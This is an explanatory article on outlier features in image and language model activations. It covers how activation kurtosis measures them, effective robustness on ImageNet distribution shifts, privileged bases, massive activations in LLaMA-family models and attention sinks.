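# Outlier features in neural network activations and what they say about robustness to distribution shift

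## What does it mean for a model to be robust to distribution shift?

Outlier features are numbers inside a neural network that are far larger than the numbers around them. An image classifier turns each photograph, layer by layer, into lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and in some networks a few positions in the list hold values many times larger than the rest. Researchers first noticed this in large language models. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) reported it in image models too. They found outlier features in many models that keep most of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, and in none of the non-robust models they compared them with. They proposed that outlier features could indicate robustness.

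A distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested on. Such mismatches are common, because the examples people use a model on rarely match the ones it learned from. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020) mentions health-care providers in Thailand whose classifiers for diabetic eye disease were tuned in the laboratory and did worse in the field. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps its accuracy (the share of images it labels correctly) when the data shifts.

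### From an image to a list of numbers

An image classifier consists of an image encoder, which turns the pixels into a list of numbers, and a linear classification head, which turns that list into one score per class. The list is called an activation vector, and each position in it is a coordinate. Intermediate layers of the encoder also produce activation vectors, but the head uses only the last one.

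For each class, the head multiplies every coordinate of the activation vector by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose the activation vector is (0.2, −0.5, 3.0) and the weights for "lion" are (1, 0, 0.5). The score for "lion" is 0.2 + 0 + 1.5 = 1.7. With weights (2, −1, 0.1), "tiger" gets 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the classifier predicts "lion". Most of the winning score comes from the one large coordinate, but that coordinate would have no effect if its weights were zero for every class.

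Researchers usually train such classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 object classes, with 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. They generally use the validation images as the test set. Below, a supervised model is a network whose encoder and head are trained together from scratch on the ImageNet labels.

Two families of encoder come up often. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a convolutional network whose layers slide small filters, mostly 3 by 3, across the image, so that each output depends on a small neighbourhood of the layer below. The ResNet's residual connections add each block's input x to the output F(x) of the layers inside it. The block passes on F(x) + x, so its layers have to learn only the change F(x). This made deep networks easier to train. Without residual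 connections, a 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), and with them the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. A standard ResNet ends by averaging its activations over all image positions, which gives the head a single activation vector.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which handles an image much as a language model handles a sentence. It cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch into a vector, called a token. ViT-B/16 (B for "base" size, 16 for patches of 16 by 16 pixels) turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patch tokens, each with 768 coordinates. The network adds information about each patch's position and puts a classification token, which corresponds to no patch, in front of the patch tokens.

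The layers then alternate between two operations. Self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and a small network processes each token separately. A residual connection adds each block's output to the token's vector, so a large value that one block writes into a coordinate stays there unless a later block cancels it. The final vector of the classification token represents the whole image.

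This difference matters when looking for unusually large activations. A vision transformer has an activation vector for every token at every layer, and a large value may appear in one token but not in the others. Both families still end with one activation vector per image.

### CLIP and the zero-shot classifier

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a way of training an image encoder without class labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, that output vectors of the same length.

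Radford and colleagues trained CLIP in batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For a batch of N pairs, the method computes the cosine similarity of every image vector with every caption vector, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. The image encoder can be a ResNet or a vision transformer, and Radford and colleagues trained both. "CLIP" now also refers to the general method, and other groups have trained CLIP models on their own data.

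This procedure doesn't use a list of classes. To build a classifier from it, one writes a short caption for each class, such as "A photo of a lion.", and feeds the captions to the text encoder. The resulting vectors become the weights of a linear head, with one row per class, and the model predicts the class whose caption vector is closest to the image vector. This is a zero-shot CLIP model, which classifies ImageNet photographs without any training on the ImageNet classes. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy by using the "A photo of a" template instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by combining 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original supervised 50-layer ResNet (ResNet-50).

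Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data from a particular task. The standard recipe for vision transformers replaces the old head with a new one that has an output for each class, then continues training on labelled examples. A fine-tuned CLIP model is a CLIP image encoder trained this way on labelled ImageNet images. A lighter alternative trains only a new head and leaves the encoder unchanged.

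### The five ImageNet shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts from synthetic ones. Natural shifts consist of unmodified images from another source. Researchers produce synthetic shifts by altering existing images with noise, blur or adversarial attacks (small pixel changes computed to cause mistakes). The comparison by Crabbé and colleagues uses five natural shifts, all with classes that are also in ImageNet.

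ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo-sharing site, images from a similar period and the same instructions to annotators. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models, while the ranking of the models hardly changed. Part of the drop may be an artefact. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found statistical biases in the construction of ImageNet-V2 and put the corrected drop at 3.6%.

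Two of the other sets change the style of the picture. ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and tattoos. The instructions to the original ImageNet annotators excluded such images. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, with 50 images each. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built it from image searches for "sketch of" each class name, restricted to black and white.

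*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tests models on photographs that workers took of household objects at home, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so a chair may lie on its side on a bed. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet, and the tested models lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy on these.

ImageNet-A differs from all of these because its images were selected using a model's errors. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes, discarded every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked 7,500 clear images from the rest. They estimate that humans classify about 90% of these correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores close to zero by construction. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than a ResNet-50 do no better than chance, while accuracy rises very steeply among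 stronger models. A low score therefore partly reflects a model's similarity to the ResNet-50 used for filtering.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts, made by distorting existing images, was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNet-V2, whose images were newly collected. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about synthetic methods, at least for changes of texture. Training on heavily distorted images reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, but no method they tested helped on every shift.

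### Measuring robustness

The simplest measure of robustness is the accuracy ratio, which is accuracy on the shifted data divided by accuracy on the original data. A model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 40% on the shifted data has a ratio of 50%. The ratio doesn't separate robustness from general accuracy, because models that score higher on ImageNet tend to keep a larger share of their accuracy anyway.

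Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and the other from 90% to 76%. The model that started at 90% is still (barely) ahead on the shifted data, yet it lost 14 points where its rival lost 5, and it would be odd to call it the more robust of the two. Their solution was to ask what accuracy on the shifted data one should expect from an ordinary model, given its ImageNet accuracy, and to count only what lies above that. They took 78 standard ImageNet models with no special robustness training, plotted shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, and found that the points fell almost exactly on a line. Effective robustness is a model's vertical distance from the line:

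effective robustness = accuracy on the shifts − accuracy the line predicts

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracies cannot go below 0 or above 1, so one first converts each accuracy x into its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit towards 100%. Crabbé and colleagues averaged accuracy over the five shifts, refitted the line to the baseline models of Taori and colleagues, and obtained (with a correlation of 0.99)

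predicted logit on the shifts = 0.76 × logit of ImageNet accuracy − 1.49

A predicted logit z corresponds to an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An ordinary model with 50% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 18% on the shifts, and one with 90% should get about 54%. Their accuracy ratios would be 37% and 61%, although neither model has any effective robustness.

OpenAI's zero-shot ViT-B/16 scores 68% on ImageNet and averages 60% on the five shifts. The logit of 0.68 is 0.754. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.917, which converts back to about 29%, the predicted accuracy on the shifts for an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The ViT-B/16 scores 31 points higher, and this gap is its effective robustness. A supervised ResNet-50 scores 70% on ImageNet and 30% on the shifts. The logit of 0.70 is 0.847, which gives a predicted logit of −0.846 and a predicted accuracy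 of 30%, so its effective robustness is zero.

The same calculation for three more of the models whose accuracies Crabbé and colleagues list gives a feel for the measure:

| Model | ImageNet | Five shifts, average | Accuracy ratio | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 68% | 60% | 88% | 29% | 31 points |
| The same model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81% | 55% | 68% | 40% | 15 points |
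| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 80% | 41% | 51% | 39% | 2 points |
| Zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50 (15 million captioned photographs) | 32% | 18% | 56% | 11% | 7 points |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 70% | 30% | 43% | 30% | 0 points |

Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 13 points but lowered accuracy on the shifts by 5, which halved the effective robustness. Radford and colleagues had seen something similar with the lighter method of fitting a new linear head to CLIP's activation vectors. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, which they estimated was about three years of progress on the benchmark, while average accuracy on their seven natural shifts fell slightly. Their zero-shot models had closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy, an advantage that later work traced mainly to the training data.

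A model can have higher effective robustness than another and still be less accurate on shifted data. The small CLIP ResNet-50 in the table gets 18% on the shifts where the supervised ResNet-50 gets 30%, so anyone who needed correct labels would choose the supervised model. The CLIP model still has higher effective robustness, because a model with only 32% accuracy on ImageNet would normally do even worse on the shifts. Taori and colleagues recommend also looking at relative robustness, the gain in shifted accuracy that a change to a model brings, since a technique can raise effective robustness while making the model worse everywhere. Effective robustness also depends on using ImageNet as the reference dataset.

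An average over five test sets can also hide particular weaknesses. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet models on validation images sorted by what was unusual about them. The CLIP models were more robust on six of ten factors, including colour, texture and object size, but less robust to objects in an unusual pose or only partly in view. So "robust" in the comparison of outlier features means robust on average to these five shifts, and such a model may still do badly on objects in unusual poses, such as overturned chairs.

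### Why look for a sign inside the model

Both measures need labelled images from the shifted distribution, which are expensive to collect. For the dragonfly class of ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs and kept 80, and the graduate students who built the dataset worked on it for several months. People who deploy a classifier in a hospital or a factory also usually don't know in advance how the images there will differ from the training images, so they can't collect a matching test set beforehand. The published shifts cover only a few of the ways images can change.

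Crabbé and colleagues suggest that practitioners who don't know the exact shift could still "get a feeling for" a pretrained model's robustness by looking for outlier features, which are visible when one runs ordinary images through the model. Their evidence is a pattern across 39 models that differ in training data and training method as well as robustness. How much can we learn about an encoder's accuracy on unfamiliar data by finding outlier features in it, and what should we conclude if there are none?

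## What is an outlier feature, and how is it detected?

An outlier feature is a coordinate of an activation vector whose value is far larger than the other coordinates of the same vector. Researchers have used several rules to define "far larger". *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) uses a fixed threshold for large language models. When the models were compressed by storing their numbers in 8 bits, they stopped losing quality once every value of magnitude 6 or more was handled separately. Under the paper's rule, a coordinate is an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions.

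A threshold of 6 does not suit every network because activations differ in scale. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the same rule to another set of language models and found no outlier features in any of its 6-billion-parameter variants. Even with a threshold of 4.2, which picked out exactly one coordinate in the smallest model, most variants had none. The next rule was relative, counting a value as large if it lies more than four standard deviations above the mean.

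In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a language model with 200 million parameters. With the threshold of 6, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They wanted a measure that needs no threshold, so they used activation kurtosis, which Crabbé and colleagues then used on image encoders.

### Activation kurtosis, step by step

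Kurtosis is a standard statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are, that is, how much of its spread comes from rare extreme values. Activation kurtosis treats the d coordinates of one activation vector h as if they were d draws from a distribution:

1. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the d coordinates.
2. Standardise each coordinate: zᵢ = (hᵢ − μ) / σ.
3. Raise each zᵢ to the fourth power and average over the d coordinates. This gives the kurtosis of one vector.
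4. Do the same for every image and average the results.

Written as one formula, for N images:

activation kurtosis = (1/N) Σₙ (1/d) Σᵢ [(hᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ − μ(h⁽ⁿ⁾)) / σ(h⁽ⁿ⁾)]⁴

The fourth power makes the statistic sensitive to extreme values. A coordinate one standard deviation from the mean contributes 1 to the sum, and a coordinate ten standard deviations away contributes 10,000. Large negative values count as much as large positive ones because the fourth power removes the sign. Here μ and σ come from the coordinates of a single vector. Statisticians more often standardise each variable across many examples, which measures how unusual a value is for that variable.

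The standard deviation is a better reference for identifying outlier features than the average, although they are often described as coordinates far above the average activation. Positive and negative values in an activation vector usually nearly cancel, so the average is close to zero. If the average is 0.02, an ordinary value of 1 is 50 times the average.

Values drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution have a kurtosis of 3, whatever their mean and standard deviation. Crabbé and colleagues treat a kurtosis far above 3 as the sign of outlier features. They don't set a cut-off, but they count a CLIP ResNet-101 with a kurtosis of 7.3 as having outlier features and a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50 with 4.6 as having none.

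They computed the statistic on the ordinary ImageNet test images, using only the last layer of each encoder, whose output goes to the classification head. They also compared zero-shot CLIP models with their fine-tuned versions layer by layer, and often found a large drop in similarity at the last layer.

### One outlier among 512 coordinates

Suppose an activation vector has 512 coordinates, the default length of CLIP's output vector in Hugging Face's software library. Suppose also that 511 of them follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the last one equals 10.

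The mean of the vector is about 10/512 = 0.02, which is small enough to ignore. The variance is the average of the squares:

(511 × 1 + 10²) / 512 = 1.19

A Gaussian value with standard deviation 1 has an average fourth power of 3, so the average fourth power of the whole vector is

(511 × 3 + 10⁴) / 512 = 22.5

Dividing each coordinate by σ before taking the fourth power is the same as dividing the average by σ⁴, the square of the variance. The kurtosis is therefore 22.5 / 1.19² ≈ 16. Without the outlier it would be 3. Other sizes give the following:

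| Size of the one outlier | Kurtosis of the vector |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 4 |
| 10 | about 16 |
| 18 | about 78 |
| 20 | about 100 |
| 50 | about 350 |
| 100 | about 460 |

The largest of 512 Gaussian values is typically a little over 3, so a value of 5 would be very unusual, yet it barely changes the kurtosis. A single vector's kurtosis also varies by around 0.2 by chance, which is one reason to average over many images. From about 10 upwards, the outlier dominates the kurtosis. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, which has 512 output coordinates, has an activation kurtosis of 74.6. One coordinate about 18 times as large as the typical spread of the others would produce that number, as would two coordinates each about 17 times as large.

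The growth slows because the outlier inflates the standard deviation it is measured against. As a single outlier grows to infinity, the kurtosis of the vector approaches d − 2 + 1/(d − 1), which is about 510 for d = 512. The maximum is roughly the number of coordinates, so an encoder with 2,048 coordinates can reach values that an encoder with 512 cannot.

For outliers of moderate size, width has the opposite effect. An outlier of size 20 gives a kurtosis of about 100 among 512 coordinates, 92 among 768, 82 among 1,024 and 57 among 2,048, because the single large term is averaged over more coordinates. Activation kurtosis is therefore not strictly comparable between encoders of different width. This matters when ranking two encoders with values of 20 and 25, but hardly at all when deciding whether a value is near 3 or near 80.

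A higher kurtosis also does not mean more outlier features, because kurtosis is highest when only one coordinate is extreme. If two of the 512 coordinates have the value 100, the kurtosis is about 240, roughly half its value when only one does.

Averaging over images also hides how kurtosis varies between them. An average activation kurtosis of 8 could come from an encoder in which every vector has one coordinate of size 7.7, or from one in which 99 images out of 100 give ordinary vectors with a kurtosis of 3 and the hundredth gives a vector with an enormous outlier and a kurtosis of 500. The distribution of per-image values would distinguish the two cases.

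### The same coordinate every time, or a different one?

Activation kurtosis is computed separately for each vector, so it doesn't depend on which coordinate is large. For example, suppose two encoders each produce vectors with one coordinate of size 20. In the first, coordinate 133 has that value for every image. In the second, coordinate 133 is large for images with stripes, coordinate 87 for images with water, and so on. Both encoders have an activation kurtosis of about 100.

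A coordinate that is always 20 is a constant offset. For every image, it adds 20 times its weight to each class score, so it can favour some classes over others but can't help tell one image from another. In the other encoder, the position of the large value carries information about the image. Researchers call this a sparse code because only a few coordinates are active for any one input. This difference matters if outlier features are supposed to indicate that a model has learned something useful about images.

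There is evidence that the offset explains much of what happens in CLIP. In *ANSEL Photobot*, Rivkin, Dudek and colleagues (2023) built a robot photographer that used CLIP to match video frames to descriptions of photographs. They noticed that the same two coordinates were always much larger than the others, numbers 413 and 644 for images and 316 and 440 for texts.

Because coordinates 316 and 440 were large for every text, any frame with high values there matched every description. The frame with the highest values on both was of extremely poor quality. The fix was to set every coordinate with a magnitude above 0.3 to zero and rescale the vector. That threshold is well above the typical coordinate, which is below 0.04 in a vector of length 1 with at least 645 coordinates.

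Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found the same pattern while studying why CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the same space. They averaged each coordinate over many images and over many captions in OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. The two averages were similar for most coordinates but very different for a few, and two coordinates were enough to separate images from texts perfectly. These coordinates varied a lot within one of the two groups and hardly at all in the other, so "constant" describes them only loosely. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, describe image vectors and text vectors, before any rescaling, as lying on two separate ellipsoid shells. Neither shell is centred at the origin, so all vectors of each kind share a common offset.

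The ViT-B/16 that Schrodi and colleagues examined has an activation kurtosis of 81.0, among the highest of the models. That value therefore probably comes partly from a few fixed coordinates with large averages. We can't infer the same for other encoders from their kurtosis alone. A simple check would be to subtract the mean activation vector over all images from each vector and recompute the kurtosis. This would remove the effect of a constant offset but leave the kurtosis of a sparse code almost unchanged.

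### Why outlier features depend on the choice of axes

Each coordinate is the activation vector's position along one axis. One could describe the same vector with different axes, just as one can describe a position on a map with a grid that points north or a grid turned by 30 degrees. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the distances and angles between vectors.

If we apply a random rotation to the vector with 511 Gaussian coordinates and one outlier of 20, its length stays at about 30, but the outlier spreads over all 512 new coordinates, adding something like 20/√512 ≈ 0.9 to each. Every coordinate now has a standard deviation of about 1.3, none stands out, and the kurtosis falls from 100 to 3.

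Applying the same rotation R to the encoder's output h and to the rows of the head's weight matrix W leaves the scores unchanged, since WRᵀRh = Wh. In a CLIP model, rotating the image and text vectors together preserves every cosine similarity. The rotated model has the same accuracy on ImageNet and on every shift, but no outlier features, so outlier features can't be mathematically necessary for robustness. If they indicate robustness, it is because of where training tends to put large values.

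This puzzle led Elhage and colleagues to kurtosis. Transformer blocks pass information to one another by adding their outputs to the token vectors. Almost every operation that reads from or writes to these vectors goes through a learned matrix, so one could rotate the vectors, adjust the matrices and get the same model. There seemed to be no reason for any single coordinate to be special.

They expected a kurtosis of 3 because, if the axes are arbitrary, each feature the network represents should point in a random direction. One can draw a random direction in a high-dimensional space by drawing every coordinate from a Gaussian distribution and rescaling the result. A sum of such directions, weighted by how active each feature is, is again Gaussian, so its kurtosis should be 3 on average. The values in their language model were far higher. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same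 activations and recomputed the kurtosis, they got almost exactly 3. This showed that the extreme values depended on how the activations lay relative to the original axes, and confirmed that the statistic behaves as the argument predicts.

Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that is special in this way a privileged basis. Under their assumptions, a kurtosis above 3 implies one. The converse doesn't hold, because the features could be aligned with the axes but happen to have Gaussian activations, which would give a kurtosis of 3. A value near 3 therefore rules out very large coordinates, on average, but individual coordinates could still be meaningful.

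They then looked for what makes the axes special. Removing the axis-dependent parts of the network's normalisation step left the outliers in place. Rotating the whole trained model barely changed its test loss, which counts against rounding errors as the explanation. They suspected Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the given axes differently from other directions, but Elhage and colleagues could not show conclusively that it was the cause. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later reported that the privileged basis disappeared when a much smaller language model was trained with plain gradient descent.

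Adam can't fully explain outlier features in image encoders. Crabbé and colleagues trained their supervised ResNets with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and got a kurtosis of 2.9. Adam may explain why large values fall on single coordinates when a network has them, but something else must cause the large values.

Like rotation, rescaling a coordinate can change the statistic without changing the predictions. Multiplying a coordinate by 20 in every activation vector and dividing the head's weights for that coordinate by 20 gives an outlier feature to an encoder that had none. This is a reason to be careful when comparing models whose last layers were normalised or scaled differently.

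Crabbé and colleagues suggest extending the definition of an outlier feature from single coordinates to any direction along which the activation vectors have an unusually large component. If two coordinates have the values 12 and 16, the component along the direction halfway between their axes is (12 + 16)/√2 ≈ 20, so that direction also qualifies. This wider definition still applies after the activations are rotated, but activation kurtosis doesn't reliably detect outlier features defined this way. They also measure privileged directions, which the encoder and the classification head both weight far more than the average direction. Rotating both parts together doesn't change this measure.

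### Other things called outliers

The word "outlier" appears in several neighbouring literatures, where it refers to different things:

| Name | What is large | Compared with what | How researchers find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier feature | One coordinate of an activation vector | The other coordinates of that vector | Activation kurtosis far above 3, or a threshold exceeded at many tokens and layers |
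| Massive activation | One entry of a hidden layer, at a particular token and coordinate | The median entry of that layer | Magnitude above 100 and around 1,000 times the median |
| High-norm token | The length of an image-patch token's whole vector | The lengths of other tokens in the same model | A cut-off for the length, or the top 2% |
| Input-level outlier activation | A coordinate's value for one unfamiliar image | Values on familiar images | A percentile of the activations on familiar images |

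Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the criterion for massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In a middle layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four such activations among about 40,000 entries for a short sentence. The largest was around 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. All were in the same two coordinates and occurred only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They behave like constants that the network uses as biases.

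At those few tokens, a massive activation is also a coordinate far larger than its neighbours, and the kurtosis of the token's vector would be close to the maximum. Unlike an outlier feature in the sense of Dettmers and colleagues, it is absent from almost all other tokens. Sun and colleagues checked for overlap by applying the older rule and requiring a coordinate to pass it on more than 90 of 100 text sequences. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations.

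Averaging kurtosis over all tokens can easily hide a massive activation. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, a single token with the maximum possible kurtosis raises the average by only about 1. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink, so examining only the last layer, as Crabbé and colleagues did for image encoders, could also miss them.

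High-norm tokens are specific to vision transformers. A vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A token of 768 coordinates with standard deviation 1 has a norm of about 28. If one coordinate rises to 100, the norm rises to about 104 and the kurtosis to about 660. If instead every coordinate becomes four times as large, the norm rises to about 111 while the kurtosis stays at 3. Both tokens have high norms, but only the first has an outlier in the sense used here. In practice, high norms and outlier coordinates often occur together. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) builds on an earlier observation that high-norm patches have massive activations in certain coordinates.

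There is no agreed cut-off for the norm. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses 60 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 100 for two larger CLIP models. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) take the 2% of a model's tokens with the largest norms over 5,000 ImageNet images. A percentile adapts to each model's scale, but it flags 2% of tokens even when all the norms are nearly equal, so a look at the distribution is needed before concluding that a model has high-norm tokens.

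Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that earlier papers used "outlier", "artifact" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. But in the image model DINOv2-L, some patches stand out in the classification token's attention map even though their vectors aren't unusually long.

In a CLIP vision transformer, a high-norm patch token can influence the classification token through attention, but Crabbé and colleagues didn't include the patch token's own activations when they computed activation kurtosis.

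Input-level outlier activations come up in out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging images that belong to none of the classes a model knows. Robustness is a different problem, in which the classes stay the same. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) examined the final activation vector of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For familiar images, the average value was nearly the same in every coordinate. For photographs of plants outside the ImageNet classes, some coordinates had sharp positive peaks. The classification head multiplied these peaks by its weights, which made the model confident about images it should not have recognised.

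Their method, also called ReAct, clips every coordinate at a ceiling c, replacing each value x by min(x, c). They set c so that 90% of the activations on familiar data lie below it, which gave c = 1.0 for this ResNet-50. The clipped vector then goes through the usual head, and the class scores are combined into a single number for how familiar the image seems. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the unclipped model wrongly accepted 58% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over four datasets. Clipping reduced that to 31% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. A ceiling at the 99th percentile did not reduce accuracy but left the error at 45%, and a ceiling at the 65th percentile gave an error of 75%, higher than with no clipping.

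The benefit depends on the architecture. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) shows the peaks clearly in a convolutional network, but in a vision transformer the activations of familiar and unfamiliar images look alike. In *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), ReAct cut the share of wrongly accepted images from 78% to 59% for Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, but slightly raised it for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. The *DAVIS* method, which adds information about how strongly each coordinate varies across the image before averaging, cut the share for Swin-B to 37%.

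ReAct clips peaks that are large compared with the same network's activations on familiar images. These peaks don't have to be large enough to produce high activation kurtosis, and a ceiling of 1.0 is far from the 18 standard deviations in the example above. Sun, Guo and Li found their peaks in a supervised ResNet-50, and Crabbé and colleagues found no outlier features in a slightly modified version of that network. An outlier feature of the constant kind appears for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Applying ReAct to the vector with an outlier of 20, with a ceiling at the 90th percentile (about 1.3), would remove nearly all of the outlier from every image. Large activations on one unfamiliar photograph are a reason to distrust the prediction for it, while outlier features are a property of the encoder, measured over thousands of ordinary images.

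## Which language and vision models have outlier features, and what do the features do there?

Researchers first noticed outlier features in language models. In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva and colleagues described "outlier dimensions" that disrupt BERT, an early text transformer, and similar networks. These outliers come from the normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size and then multiply every coordinate by a learned weight. According to Sun and colleagues' summary of this early work, a few of these weights are far larger than the rest, and setting them to zero makes a language model's performance collapse. Also in 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found coordinates as large as 3,000 in the second-to-last layer of the language model GPT-2. Those few coordinates dominated several standard measures of similarity between activation vectors.

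Outlier features became an engineering problem once people began to compress large language models. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If all the activations lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart. If one coordinate is 60, the 256 values must cover −60 to 60, so they are 0.47 apart, and every activation with magnitude below about 0.24 rounds to zero. Dettmers and colleagues therefore handled large values separately.

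### Massive activations work as fixed biases

Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the LLaMA, Mistral, Falcon, MPT, Phi and GPT-2 families of language models. The largest value is about 1,300 in LLaMA2-13B, about 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and over 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B, while the median activation in the first two models is 0.3 to 0.4. Massive activations always fall on a few fixed coordinates, but the tokens that have them differ by model. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 only the first token has them, while in Mixtral-8x7B and Phi-2 they also appear at punctuation marks and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

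The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the largest in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15. To find out what these activations do, Sun and colleagues ran each model up to the layer where they first appear, overwrote those few numbers, and ran the remaining layers as normal. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between (lower is better), and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

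| Model | Change to the massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing four activations in LLaMA2-7B reduced its accuracy to 37%, about what random guessing would give on these questions. Zeroing four activations of median size had no effect.

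Massive activations behave like the bias b in a linear layer, y = Wx + b, which is a list of numbers fixed in training and the same for every input. Later layers rely on the value of a massive activation, because the model collapses when it is set to zero. They make no use of its small variations from text to text, because the results don't change when it is replaced by its average. How far this generalises is less certain. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which suppressing massive activations left some models unharmed.

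### Attention sinks

The networks use the bias in self-attention, where every token has a key and a value, both computed from its vector. A token gathering information compares its query with all the keys, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. Because the weights must add up to 1, a token has to put weight somewhere even when the other tokens have no useful information for it. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues observed that language models put much of this weight on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

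Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens that hold massive activations, including the full stops. This happens because the normalisation before each attention step divides a token's vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared coordinate. For a first token in LLaMA2-7B with two coordinates at 2,557 and −1,507 and the other 4,094 mostly below 1, the root mean square is about 46, almost entirely because of the two large values. Division turns those values into 55 and −32 and an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.004, so whatever the token was, its vector is now close to zero in nearly every coordinate except those two.

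The key and value computed from such a vector are therefore nearly the same for every text. In LLaMA2-7B the scores for ordinary keys are mostly negative and those for these constant keys slightly positive, so softmax gives the constant keys most of the weight. If C is the set of tokens with massive activations, the attention output for a token splits into two sums:

output = Σ (i in C) pᵢvᵢ + Σ (i not in C) pᵢvᵢ

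The first sum was almost identical for all tokens and similar across prompts, so it acts as a constant added to every output.

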